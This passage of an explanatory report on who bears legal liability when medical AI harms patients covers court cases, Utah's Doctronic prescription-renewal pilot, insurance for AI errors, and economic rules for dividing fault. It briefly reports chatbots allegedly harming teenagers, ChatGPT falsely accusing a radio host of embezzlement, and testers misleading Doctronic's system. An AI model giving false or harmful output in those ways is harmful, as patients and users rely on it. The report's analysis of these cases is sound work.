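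But the court did not treat the license as excusing HeartWise's own mistakes. It accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate criteria in the software. Alicia Sampson lost partly because her complaint didn't allege that HeartWise had failed at either. It alleged failures to diagnose, interpret and refer, which were the doctors' tasks.

She also had no evidence that HeartWise had been negligent. Her experts described the program as a screening tool, not a diagnostic one. Neither testified that the software should have marked the ultrasound abnormal, so the court had no proof that it had erred. Her cardiologist blamed the clinic for using the program on someone so young, since it was built for people in their fifties, and said, "I'm not criticizing HeartWise." On appeal she argued that the program was badly designed, but she had not alleged that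 in her complaint and her experts had not supported it.

The court's last reason rested on an Alabama statute that governs claims about negligent medical care. Both sides agreed that the statute didn't apply to HeartWise. Since the alleged mistakes were mistakes in medical care, the court held that HeartWise couldn't be at fault for them.

Alicia Sampson's fraud claim against HeartWise did not depend on the license. She alleged that its website had promised that the program would detect serious health risks, and that this helped persuade her husband to go to the clinic. His mother testified that she thought he would have gone on his sister's advice alone, but also that the family had looked at the website together before deciding. The court held that a jury could believe the website had influenced him. The claim against the clinic failed because he was already there for his appointment when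 he saw its sign and brochures.

Justice Cook dissented on the fraud claim. He pointed out that when an intake form asked how Sampson had heard of the clinic, Sampson had written "Sister" and left the internet box unmarked. The majority did not decide whether the website was misleading or had contributed to the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court.

The majority revived the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors because those defendants had never asked the trial court to dismiss them. Two justices dissented because Alicia Sampson had not given the trial court a chance to correct its mistake. Nobody had yet found the doctors negligent. The outcome of the revived claims does not appear to be public.

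### What *Sampson* means for the missed bleed

The patient in the missed-bleed example could avoid many of Alicia Sampson's problems by accusing the developer of mistakes in its own work. The complaint could allege that the threshold was too high and that the developer hid the miss rate for small bleeds. An expert could support the first allegation with the software's score for the scan. *Sampson* wouldn't prevent such a claim, even if the license had the same clinical-judgment clause.

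The developer would also find it harder to argue that it left interpretation to doctors. HeartWise's software compared measurements with a list of normal ranges. The head-scan software examines the images and reports whether there is a bleed, so its developer does part of the interpretation, whatever the license calls it. The developer could still blame the radiologist, who had the final decision.

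The fraud claim would be less useful to a stroke patient. Alicia Sampson had to show that her husband relied on the advertising, but a patient arriving by ambulance has never heard of the software. The hospital may have relied on the developer's advertising when it bought the software, and could try to sue for fraud itself.

A disclaimer can also affect a claim by someone who never agreed to it, because it changes how people understand the output. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. Walters had not accepted any terms in that conversation, but in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

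This reasoning is harder to apply to the head-scan software. A hospital buys it so that doctors can act on its results, and a general warning that the software may make mistakes doesn't help a radiologist decide which results to doubt.

### Users who clicked "agree"

American courts generally enforce online terms, including a chatbot's, if the user had reasonable notice of them and clearly agreed, even if the user didn't read them. Suppose ChatGPT tells a user with chest pain, who pays $20 a month for the service, that the pain is indigestion. The user stays at home, has a heart attack and loses $1 million in earnings and medical costs. If a court enforced the liability cap in ChatGPT's terms, the user could recover at most $240, which is a year of subscription fees.

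The user could argue that the cap is unconscionable. This argument is stronger for an individual than it was for Mortenson, because the user had no lawyer and no chance to negotiate. In an early example, *Brower v. Gateway 2000* (1998), a New York court held that a computer company's arbitration clause was too harsh to enforce. The clause required customers to use a French arbitration organization, pay $4,000 in advance (half of it nonrefundable), and pay the other side's legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court of Washington contrasted this case with *Mortenson*.

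The Supreme Court of Washington, which decided *Mortenson*, has also refused to enforce a contract term against individuals. In *Tadych v. Noble Ridge Construction, Inc.* (2022), a couple's contract with their builder gave them one year to sue over defects. They sued three years after moving in, and a five-judge majority held that the limit was substantively unconscionable, according to Stoel Rives' *Home Builder Alert*. Justice Charles Johnson wrote both this opinion and the one in *Mortenson*. Like a cap on liability, a deadline for suing can leave a customer with no useful remedy.

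Consumer protection statutes may offer limited help because many were written for physical goods. The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act prevents a seller that gives a written warranty from disclaiming all implied ones, but it covers only tangible products for personal or household use (Terms.Law, *The Legal Limits of Disclaiming Warranties*, 2025). It could apply to a home heart monitor that contains software, but probably not to a chatbot on a website. The Uniform Commercial Code's presumption against limiting damages for injury also applies only to consumer goods. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act voids any waiver of its protections, but courts have disagreed about whether it covers software.

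The law is much clearer in Britain. Under the *Unfair terms* part of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't use a consumer contract to exclude or limit liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. Personal injury includes disease and mental harm. The $240 cap therefore couldn't limit a British user's claim over the heart attack. The user would still have to prove that OpenAI was negligent and that a better answer would have led them to seek help in time.

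### *Tunkl* and hospital waivers

An older American case may offer the best argument against a cap on liability for bad medical advice. Before Hugo Tunkl was admitted to a University of California hospital, he signed a form releasing it from liability for its employees' negligence. He was in great pain and sedated at the time. Tunkl sued over the negligence of two doctors and died before the case ended.

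In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's highest court held that the release was invalid because it affected the public interest. The court listed six features that such a transaction may have and explained that it needn't have all of them. Nearly all the features of the hospital's transaction could also be found in a chatbot that gives health advice:

| Feature | The hospital in *Tunkl* | A chatbot giving health advice |
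|---|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Yes | Yes for medical advice, less clearly for general conversation |
| The service is important and often a necessity | Yes | Arguable, especially for people who can't get a doctor |
| It is open to any member of the public who qualifies | Yes | Yes |
| The company has much more bargaining power | Yes | Yes |
| The standard contract has no option to pay more for protection against negligence | Yes | Usually |
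| The customer is under the company's control | Yes | Not really, since the user can ignore the advice |

The comparison is closest for a product that invites people to connect their medical records and ask about their health. It is weaker for a general chatbot whose developer tells people not to use it for medical decisions, particularly if the developer enforces that rule. A court would also have to decide whether to treat a $240 cap as a release. Under the cap, a user who lost $1 million could recover only 0.024 percent of it, so the two differ little in practice.

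*Tunkl* is a California decision, and not all states follow it. Courts that follow it have often rejected waivers for essential services but upheld them for voluntary recreation such as skiing. A developer could argue that a chatbot is closer to recreation because nobody has to use one. That argument gets weaker as more people rely on chatbots for advice they would otherwise seek from a doctor.

### Arbitration and recent chatbot cases

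Many users will never get a court to consider these arguments, because their terms require arbitration. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, American courts must enforce most arbitration agreements unless an ordinary contract defense such as unconscionability applies, and few modern clauses are as harsh as the one in *Brower*. If the clause is enforced, an arbitrator would usually decide whether the cap was valid, and that decision wouldn't bind any court or help the next user.

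The lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers raise a further difficulty because minors can often cancel their contracts. A Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration over harm to her son by arguing that he had accepted its terms at 15. She said those terms capped the company's liability at $100. Character.AI denied having claimed that limit in her case. In January 2026 it agreed to settle lawsuits by several families, which avoided a public ruling on the cap in those cases.

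OpenAI has relied on its terms in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company in California. In its answer that November, OpenAI cited terms that require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and state that people use it at their own risk. It also denied that ChatGPT had caused his death.

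A court might refuse to enforce the terms' limit on liability against a minor's family but still let a jury consider violations of the terms as evidence that the user had misused the product. Raine's parents could reply that OpenAI should have expected teenagers to ignore the rules and designed ChatGPT accordingly. The dispute would then be about whether the product was reasonably safe, which a license alone can't settle.

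## Software that acts without a clinician, and who insures it

A clinical-judgment clause helps the developer because it leaves the final decision to a clinician. If software acts without a clinician, the developer can't argue that a reviewer should have caught the error, and the patient has no reviewer to sue. Some person or organization therefore has to agree in advance to accept liability for the result, and be able to pay damages.

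### The diabetic eye test

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, often with no early symptoms. IDx-DR lets a family doctor's office test for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, without an eye specialist. Staff photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either referral to a specialist or another test in a year. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous AI system to receive FDA authorization (Robeznieks, *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*). Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore.

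The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Artificial intelligence the new eye doctor* reports that, in the trial that supported the authorization, the software detected 87.2 percent of patients who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those who didn't. If a clinic tested 1,000 people and 100 of them had that condition, the software would miss about 13 of them and wrongly refer about 84 of the others.

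The company's founder, the eye doctor Michael Abràmoff, thinks developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its output. In DocWire News' *Medical industry takes an important step towards embracing AI*, he says the company has been "practicing" this for years. It has also carried malpractice insurance, which doctors and hospitals normally buy. The company has a commercial reason to accept liability. Most family doctors can't read retinal photographs well enough to check the result, and few would want the test if they had to answer for a diagnosis they couldn't make themselves.

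The company accepts liability for the diagnosis, not for everything the clinic does with the test. These invented cases show roughly where the line falls:

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer for it |
|---|---|
| The photographs were clear, but the software missed serious retinopathy | The developer |
| The clinic tested someone who already had a diagnosis of retinopathy, which the FDA's authorization doesn't cover | The clinic |
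| The software couldn't read the photographs, and the clinic didn't arrange another examination | The clinic |
| The software recommended a referral, but nobody told the patient | The clinic |
| The patient had glaucoma, which the test doesn't look for | The clinic, if it told the patient that the test was a full eye examination |

Even in the first case, accepting liability probably doesn't mean paying for every miss. The patient might still have to prove that the software was defective or the company careless, and the company could reply that some misses were to be expected from its trial results. But the company has given up the argument, which most developers of medical software keep, that the family doctor should have caught the error.

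### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so a company can test a product. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions, and the service started in January 2026. The chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

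*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances and injections. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot also excludes higher-risk medications, but the list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

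Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the checks:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software searches a national prescription database for a more recent prescription.
3. The chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
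4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software sends it to the pharmacy.

A Doctronic physician takes over if the database shows a different dose, the patient's answers conflict or the case is too complex. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any time.

In the first phase, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so the software is still assistive. Under the original agreement, this phase covered the first 250 patients. Physicians would review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they went to the pharmacy, and later only 5 to 10 percent of renewals a month. The state has since tightened the first phase by requiring 250 renewals for each group of drugs. This is an improvement, because 250 safe renewals of birth control pills are no evidence that the software can safely renew blood thinners.

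### What Utah waived

The state agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorize prescription renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided the clinician relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. Patients kept all their rights to sue. Doctronic also promised to cover the state agencies' losses from any claims over the pilot.

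According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a licensed physician's name appears on every refill, so there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order", and the licensing standards for clinicians in these pilots are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic waiver. Once the software works alone, the named physician may never have seen the case and couldn't explain the decision, and the state has agreed not to discipline the physician for that. A patient could still sue the physician, but would have to show that someone who never saw the case was negligent.

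Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, and company officials said the policy was intended to hold the software to a standard comparable to a human clinician's (Medical Economics). The state's current rules require companies in its pilots to have such insurance or to self-insure before they enroll a patient. The companies' user terms also can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, although software licenses usually include such disclaimers.

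Self-insurance means the company pays claims from its own money, so it protects patients only if the company has enough. Doctronic's agreement requires it to have "financial resources" but doesn't set an amount.

A malpractice policy pays only if the company owes the patient something, and having the policy doesn't create that obligation. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled when a company would be liable, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet."

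### Results of the pilot

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months of the pilot, when physicians were still checking every case. The software recommended renewal for about 72 of every 100 requests and passed the other 28 to a physician. The first physician to review each recommended renewal agreed with it 91 percent of the time, and either the first or a second physician thought it was appropriate 97 percent of the time. Physicians thought the software had been too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it passed on.

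The remaining 3 percent of renewals matter most once the software works alone. At the same rates, 10,000 requests would produce about 7,200 renewals, including about 216 that neither physician would have approved on the information available. Checking a random 10 percent of renewals would find about 22 of these, but only after the pharmacy had received the prescriptions. Most of the 216 would probably do no harm, since the physicians often just wanted more information.

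The agreement rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and doctors who see a machine's recommendation tend to follow it. The state has started an independent review. The American College of Physicians (2026) objected in June that agreement rates alone don't show the renewals are safe.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that could be exploited by deliberately misleading the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The lack of reported incidents was encouraging, but a physician had approved every renewal up to then.

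In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, arguing that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it didn't answer the board's concern about later phases. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

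It is unclear whether the federal government should regulate Doctronic's chatbot as a medical device. The company's executives consider it part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah has meanwhile approved other pilots. Legion Health and August AI also renew prescriptions, and Nolla Health's software can diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams from an approved list. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the experiment. Doctronic's original term ended that month, and any extension needed the state's approval.

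### Hospitals and AI labs

Doctronic chose one task and bought insurance for it. Hospitals and the leading AI labs are finding it harder to agree about agents, which can carry out many tasks. Brian Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that develops guidance on medical AI. In October 2026 he described a "standoff" between many health systems and the labs over "who's going to be responsible and control the agents", as Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*.

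Control and liability are hard to separate. Suppose an AI agent reads test results, orders follow-up scans and messages patients. The hospital decides which records the agent can open and which orders it can place, while the AI lab decides how the underlying model behaves and when to replace it. If the hospital has to pay for the agent's mistakes, it will want to keep an old version until it has tested the new one, see a record of every step, and be able to switch the agent off. If the lab accepts liability, it will want to limit what the hospital lets the agent do.

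Anderson said that for now the health system is responsible when something goes wrong. Hospitals also worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. The article relies on Anderson's account and doesn't name any of the hospitals or labs, so it's hard to tell how common these disputes are or what terms each side has offered.

Anderson thinks Doctronic's insurance might be a sign that more technology companies will accept some of the liability. That seems most likely for software with a narrow purpose, since an insurer can study Doctronic's 190 drugs and fixed list of questions.

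### How insurance turns liability into a price

An insurer accepts an uncertain loss in return for a fixed payment, the premium. It sets the premium by multiplying how often it expects to pay by how much it expects to pay each time, then adding its costs, a profit and a margin for what it doesn't know.

Suppose a company charges $4 to renew a prescription, and each harmful renewal costs it $1 million in compensation. If one renewal in a million is harmful, the expected compensation is $1 per renewal, a quarter of the fee. If one in 200,000 is harmful, it is $5 per renewal, more than the fee.

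A small pilot can't distinguish between these rates. If 250 renewals cause no serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 84. To be fairly confident that it is below 1 in 200,000, an insurer would need to see about 600,000 renewals without serious harm. Until then, it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often and how seriously physicians disagree with the software.

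To set a premium, an insurer would want to know:

- how many patients the software will handle, and how sick they are;
- how often each version errs, and in which kinds of patients;
- how likely anyone is to catch an error before it does harm;
- how much an injured patient typically loses;
- how likely a court is to hold this company liable, and for what share;
- which losses the company has accepted or passed on by contract.

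Insurers can estimate most of the risk of covering doctors from decades of claims. There are almost no claims involving autonomous software, so an insurer may charge a lot, offer only a low limit or refuse to cover it.

Software also makes large losses more likely to occur together. An insurer that covers 300 radiologists can expect their mistakes to be mostly independent. If 300 hospitals install the same faulty update, and it causes a $5 million injury at each of 20 hospitals before anyone notices, a single mistake costs $100 million. An insurer can protect itself by capping its total payments at, say, $10 million a year, but the 20 patients would then get an average of $500,000 from the policy.

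When an insurer has good information, the premium gives the developer a reason to make its software safer. A developer that halves its rate of serious errors should pay less, and can compare the saving with the cost of the work.

### What ordinary policies cover

Insurers call it "silent AI" when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Malpractice policies often do neither, because they cover claims over a doctor's professional services without listing the tools the doctor uses. A radiologist who carelessly accepts a wrong "no bleed" result from the software would therefore usually be covered. It is less clear whether a hospital's policy covers software that acted alone, since the insurer could argue that no professional provided a service. Indigo's *AI Liability & Medical Malpractice*, a malpractice insurer's guide from May 2026, says there is "no clear answer yet" about who is liable.

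General liability insurance, which most businesses buy, covers injuries and property damage from their premises, operations or products. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) excludes only personal and advertising injury, so it would affect a claim that a company's chatbot defamed someone but not a claim that it injured a patient. The third exclusion applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

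Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a broad definition of generative AI, which covers machine-learning systems with "the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies. The head-scan software only sorts scans into two groups, but an insurer could argue that the line of text reporting "no bleed" is a response. American courts often read unclear exclusions against the insurer, so the hospital or developer might win that dispute, but they would have to pay legal fees first.

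Each insurer decides whether to use the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them. The number of policies that now contain one is harder to know.

The exclusions may matter more to developers than to hospitals, whose general liability policies often exclude medical services already. A developer could find that none of its policies covers an injured patient:

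| Policy | What it normally covers | Why it might not pay for a patient's injury |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Claims over professional medical services | The developer may not have one, or the software's output may not count as a professional service |
| General liability | Bodily injury and property damage | It may now exclude generative AI |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from faulty software | It often excludes bodily injury |
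| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks on computers | It usually excludes bodily injury |

A hospital needs to ask whether the developer's insurance policy covers bodily injury caused by the software's output. If it asks only whether the developer is insured, it could easily miss a gap in that coverage.

### New policies for AI errors

The law firm Fenwick says that insurers whose policies did not mention AI are now adding either exclusions or explicit cover, and that exclusions are more common. The German insurer Munich Re has offered explicit cover since 2018, insuring developers' promises about how well their AI will perform. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

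Insuring performance suits the insurer, which can test the software before agreeing to a target, but it suits injured patients less well. A policy that pays only if the head-scan software misses more than 5 percent of bleeds would pay nothing if it missed exactly 5 percent, even to a patient with a valid claim for failure to warn about small bleeds. A malpractice policy like Doctronic's should be more useful to patients because it depends on whether the company is liable for an injury, not on the software's average performance. But public accounts of Doctronic's policy don't give its limit or exclusions, which determine how much a patient could collect.

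### When the developer can't pay

A patient who wins a lawsuit can collect only what the defendant or its insurer is able to pay. Suppose a patient wins $5 million from a start-up that has $300,000 in assets and no insurance. The patient can collect at most 6 percent of the award, and possibly nothing if lenders have first claim on the assets. If the software was assisting a clinician, the patient might also have a claim against an insured hospital, but someone who used a chatbot at home may have nobody else to sue.

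A small policy helps only a little. If the start-up's policy has a $1 million limit that includes defense costs, spending $400,000 on defense leaves $600,000. That sum and the start-up's own assets would give the patient at most $900,000, or 18 percent.

Timing can also leave a patient without cover. Malpractice policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If an eye test misses retinopathy in 2026 and the developer closes in 2027, a patient who starts to lose their sight in 2028 may find no policy that applies, unless the developer paid extra to cover later claims.

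A developer with few assets also has less reason to be careful, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. The start-up with $300,000 would lose money by spending $500,000 to prevent a $5 million injury, because it could never lose more than $300,000 in court. The AMA wants the law to require developers to carry insurance. If the start-up had to carry $5 million of it, the insurer would have a reason to check the software and charge more if it was unsafe.

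## Proposals for dividing liability

Compulsory insurance would help ensure that developers can pay damages, but legislators and courts would still have to decide when developers are liable. Economists often start from Calabresi's rule that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to prevent it, and others don't spend money on less effective precautions.

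### The Hand formula

A related American test for carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore, so nobody was on board to call for help. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Under this test, someone who fails to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L.

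For example, if there is a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000, the expected loss (P × L) is $100. Failing to take a precaution that removes the risk is negligent if the precaution costs $50, but not if it costs $150. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so economists compare their cost with the expected loss they prevent.

In the hospital with 10,000 head scans, the software misses 5 of the 100 bleeds and the radiologist catches 2 of those 5. The other 3 cost an average of $100,000 each, or $300,000 a year. Each party could reduce that loss, at these invented costs:

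| Party | Precaution | Yearly cost (B) | Expected loss prevented (P × L) | Cost per $1 of loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Spend one more minute on each unflagged scan, and catch 3 of the 5 missed bleeds instead of 2 | $39,000 | $100,000 | $0.39 |
| Hospital | Have a second radiologist read the 200 scans of patients about to get the clot-dissolving drug | $4,200 | $150,000 | $0.03 |
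| Developer | Retrain the software to miss 4 bleeds in 100 instead of 5 | $3 million | $18 million at 300 hospitals | $0.17 |

The hospital's figure is based on the assumptions that all the serious losses happen to patients who get the drug and that the second radiologist finds half of the bleeds still missed. The developer's figure accounts for the bleeds the radiologist would have caught anyway. Retraining therefore cuts the bleeds missed at each hospital from 3 to 2.4, which is worth $60,000.

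All three precautions pass the Hand test, so any party that skipped its precaution was careless. Calabresi's rule places liability on the hospital, because its precaution costs by far the least relative to the harm it prevents.

The precautions also affect one another. If the hospital and the developer both take theirs, the yearly loss falls to $120,000. The radiologist's extra minute would then prevent only $40,000 of loss but still cost $39,000, so it would barely be worthwhile. A reading that would be careless at a badly run hospital could therefore be reasonable at a well-run one.

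The developer's duty depends on how many customers it has. With only 10 hospitals as customers, retraining would cost $3 million and prevent $600,000 of loss, so by this formula a small developer wouldn't be negligent for selling the weaker software. The developer would need at least 50 hospitals for the prevented loss to cover the cost of retraining.

Courts rarely have figures this good, and the developer knows the most about its software's miss rate and the cost of improving it. The formula also measures loss in money. Lost earnings make up much of the damages in many injury cases, so applying it literally would justify less care for poorer patients. Most juries never hear the formula and simply decide whether the defendant took reasonable care.

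### Chan on the record of a decision

Any rule about fault depends on what a court can find out afterwards. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) presents an economic model of this problem for AI that acts as a doctor. The model centers on the legally usable record, meaning the inputs, logs, warnings, prescriptions, follow-up instructions and outcomes that can be used to assign responsibility in courts, insurance, contracts and regulation.

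If an AI doctor prescribes a drug for high blood pressure and the patient later has a stroke, the dose may have been too low, the patient may have stopped taking the pills, or the disease may have progressed despite good treatment. If pharmacy records and home readings show which happened, a court can make the developer pay in full for its own errors and nothing else. Chan finds that strong liability for the AI's errors then gives everyone a reason to take the right amount of care, which is the ideal of accident law.

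If the record shows only a prescription and a stroke, there may be no rule that achieves this. Making the developer pay for every stroke encourages careful dosing, but it also insures patients who skip their pills. Few people would risk a stroke for the chance of compensation, so patients may not change their behavior much. The developer might respond more, by turning away patients who seem unlikely to follow instructions.

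Sometimes two causes combine. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, 10 have a stroke if they get the right dose and take it, 15 if either the dose is wrong or they skip pills, and 40 if both happen. For a patient who got the wrong dose and also skipped pills, it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. Chan argues that the law should instead use a score for marginal responsibility. The right dose would have prevented 25 of the 40 strokes, so a simple version of that score gives the developer a 62.5 percent share. Taking the pills would also have prevented 25, so the patient's share is the same, and the two add up to 125 percent. A court dividing a fixed sum between developer and patient can't charge both in full.

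Chan shows when the best rule is no liability, strict liability, negligence, a safe harbor, comparative fault (which divides the loss by each side's share of the blame) or a continuous warranty. No single rule is best everywhere. The general economics of accidents suggests how three of them compare:

- Negligence works well when the record shows what precautions someone took and a court can judge whether they were enough. A radiologist's reading often fits, because experts can look at the same scan later.
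- Strict liability works well when one party controls most of the risk but outsiders can't tell how careful it was. This fits a developer's choice of training data. A developer that pays for every miss will retrain the software when that is worthwhile, without a court having to calculate B.
- A safe harbor, which protects anyone who meets a stated standard, works well when compliance is easy to check and the standard really does make patients safer. It is most useful if courts would often get individual cases wrong.

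Developers can also shape the record, a practice Chan calls "algorithmic defensive design". A chatbot could end every answer with advice to see a doctor, which would look careful in a log even if users had learned to ignore it. The head-scan software could store the words "no bleed" but delete the score of 0.44, so the patient's expert could not show that a lower threshold would have caught the bleed. If the radiologist had to tick a box to confirm an independent review, the developer would have evidence against the radiologist whether or not the review took place.

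Lawmakers who choose a liability rule also need to decide what developers must record and for how long. The EU's new product liability law partly addresses this by presuming a product is defective if its developer doesn't produce evidence when a court orders it to.

### The AMA's framework and policy

The American Medical Association published its framework for clinical AI liability on October 29, 2026. The framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and it opposes indemnity clauses that benefit developers (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

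The AMA's general principle is close to Calabresi's. Tanner reports that the AMA wants to hold accountable whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. Physicians can't control much of how companies build AI or how hospitals install it, so the AMA argues that they shouldn't be expected to act as the safeguard between the software and the patient (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

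In November the AMA adopted a policy that turns this into requests for legislation. Bettelheim describes its main parts:

- Federal and state laws should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors if they require physicians to use a particular product.
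- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance.
- They should also have to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The AMA's best example is a recommendation that looks sensible but is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check what data the software used. In that case, the burden of precaution (B in the Hand formula) is very high for the physician and probably much lower for the hospital or developer that connected the software to the records.

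The rule about required products is also persuasive, because a radiologist who has to use the head-scan software can't avoid its risks by refusing it, and the hospital that requires it can test it first. The AMA has asked for something similar since about 2019, when it sought "clearly aligned liability and incentives for mandatory uses" of AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye test, has welcomed the AMA's recommendation that developers of autonomous AI accept liability for its output.

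The general shield is harder to defend, partly because its scope depends so heavily on the phrase "as intended". A developer could instruct radiologists to examine every scan as carefully as they would without the software. The shield would then not cover a radiologist who cut the search short because of the software's answer, although experiments suggest that many competent radiologists do this. If legislators read the phrase more loosely, the shield could protect a radiologist who barely looked at the scan.

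The shield would also protect physicians unevenly. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "no bleed" result could argue that the product caused the injury, but one who wrongly dismisses a correct flag could not. Bettelheim reports that physicians who disagree with AI already face more legal risk, and the shield would give them another reason to agree with it.

The patient could lose money too. In the American version of the missed bleed, the jury splits the fault 70 to 30 between the radiologist and the developer. If the radiologist were immune and nobody took on that share, the patient would get only the developer's $1.5 million. The AMA wants liability to move to developers and sometimes to health systems, which would avoid this, but a legislature could pass the shield without moving the liability to anyone else.

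The AMA represents doctors, who would pay less under its policy. It has not always sounded so certain that liability belongs with others. Medical Economics reported that a speaker at one AMA panel said physicians should understand that "they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". But the speaker also wanted developers to disclose more so that physicians could meet that responsibility.

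### Hospitals, device makers and patients' lawyers

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how well AI performs, because its flaws can be hard to see from outside, according to Bettelheim. Groups representing health care providers have also asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices that use generative AI, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

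That argument is right about the model but doesn't fully account for the hospital. The developer can compare results from 300 hospitals, but it can't see that one of them gives radiologists 30 seconds per scan. In the calculation above, the cheapest precaution was one the hospital could take.

AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has so far argued mainly about regulation. It wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk (Bettelheim). Such rules affect liability indirectly, because monitoring after sale produces much of the evidence that a patient or hospital would need to prove a defect. ArentFox Schiff notes that AI vendors may resist broad indemnities in contract negotiations, especially where they use a customer's data to improve models for other clients.

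Lawyers who represent patients have long opposed caps on damages and immunity for defendants. They have a financial interest in the matter, since they usually earn a share of what their clients recover. They would presumably welcome clearer claims against developers and oppose a shield for physicians, which would remove a defendant with malpractice insurance. They are also concerned that suing is already difficult. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* tells health professionals that few negligent injuries become claims and that plaintiffs in AI cases face significant hurdles. Requiring patients to work out which of three parties was at fault could leave even more injuries uncompensated.

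Some observers think courts are solving the problem without new laws. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The rulings in *Garcia* and *Mobley* lend some support to his view, but they only allowed claims to proceed.

### Four other ways to divide the loss

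Other proposals change who the patient claims from, or what the patient has to prove:

| Proposal | Who would pay for the missed bleed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Liability by stage | The hospital or radiologist while the software is assistive, and the developer once it is autonomous | A product's official stage may not match how people use it |
| Enterprise liability | The hospital | It pays for errors in software it didn't design |
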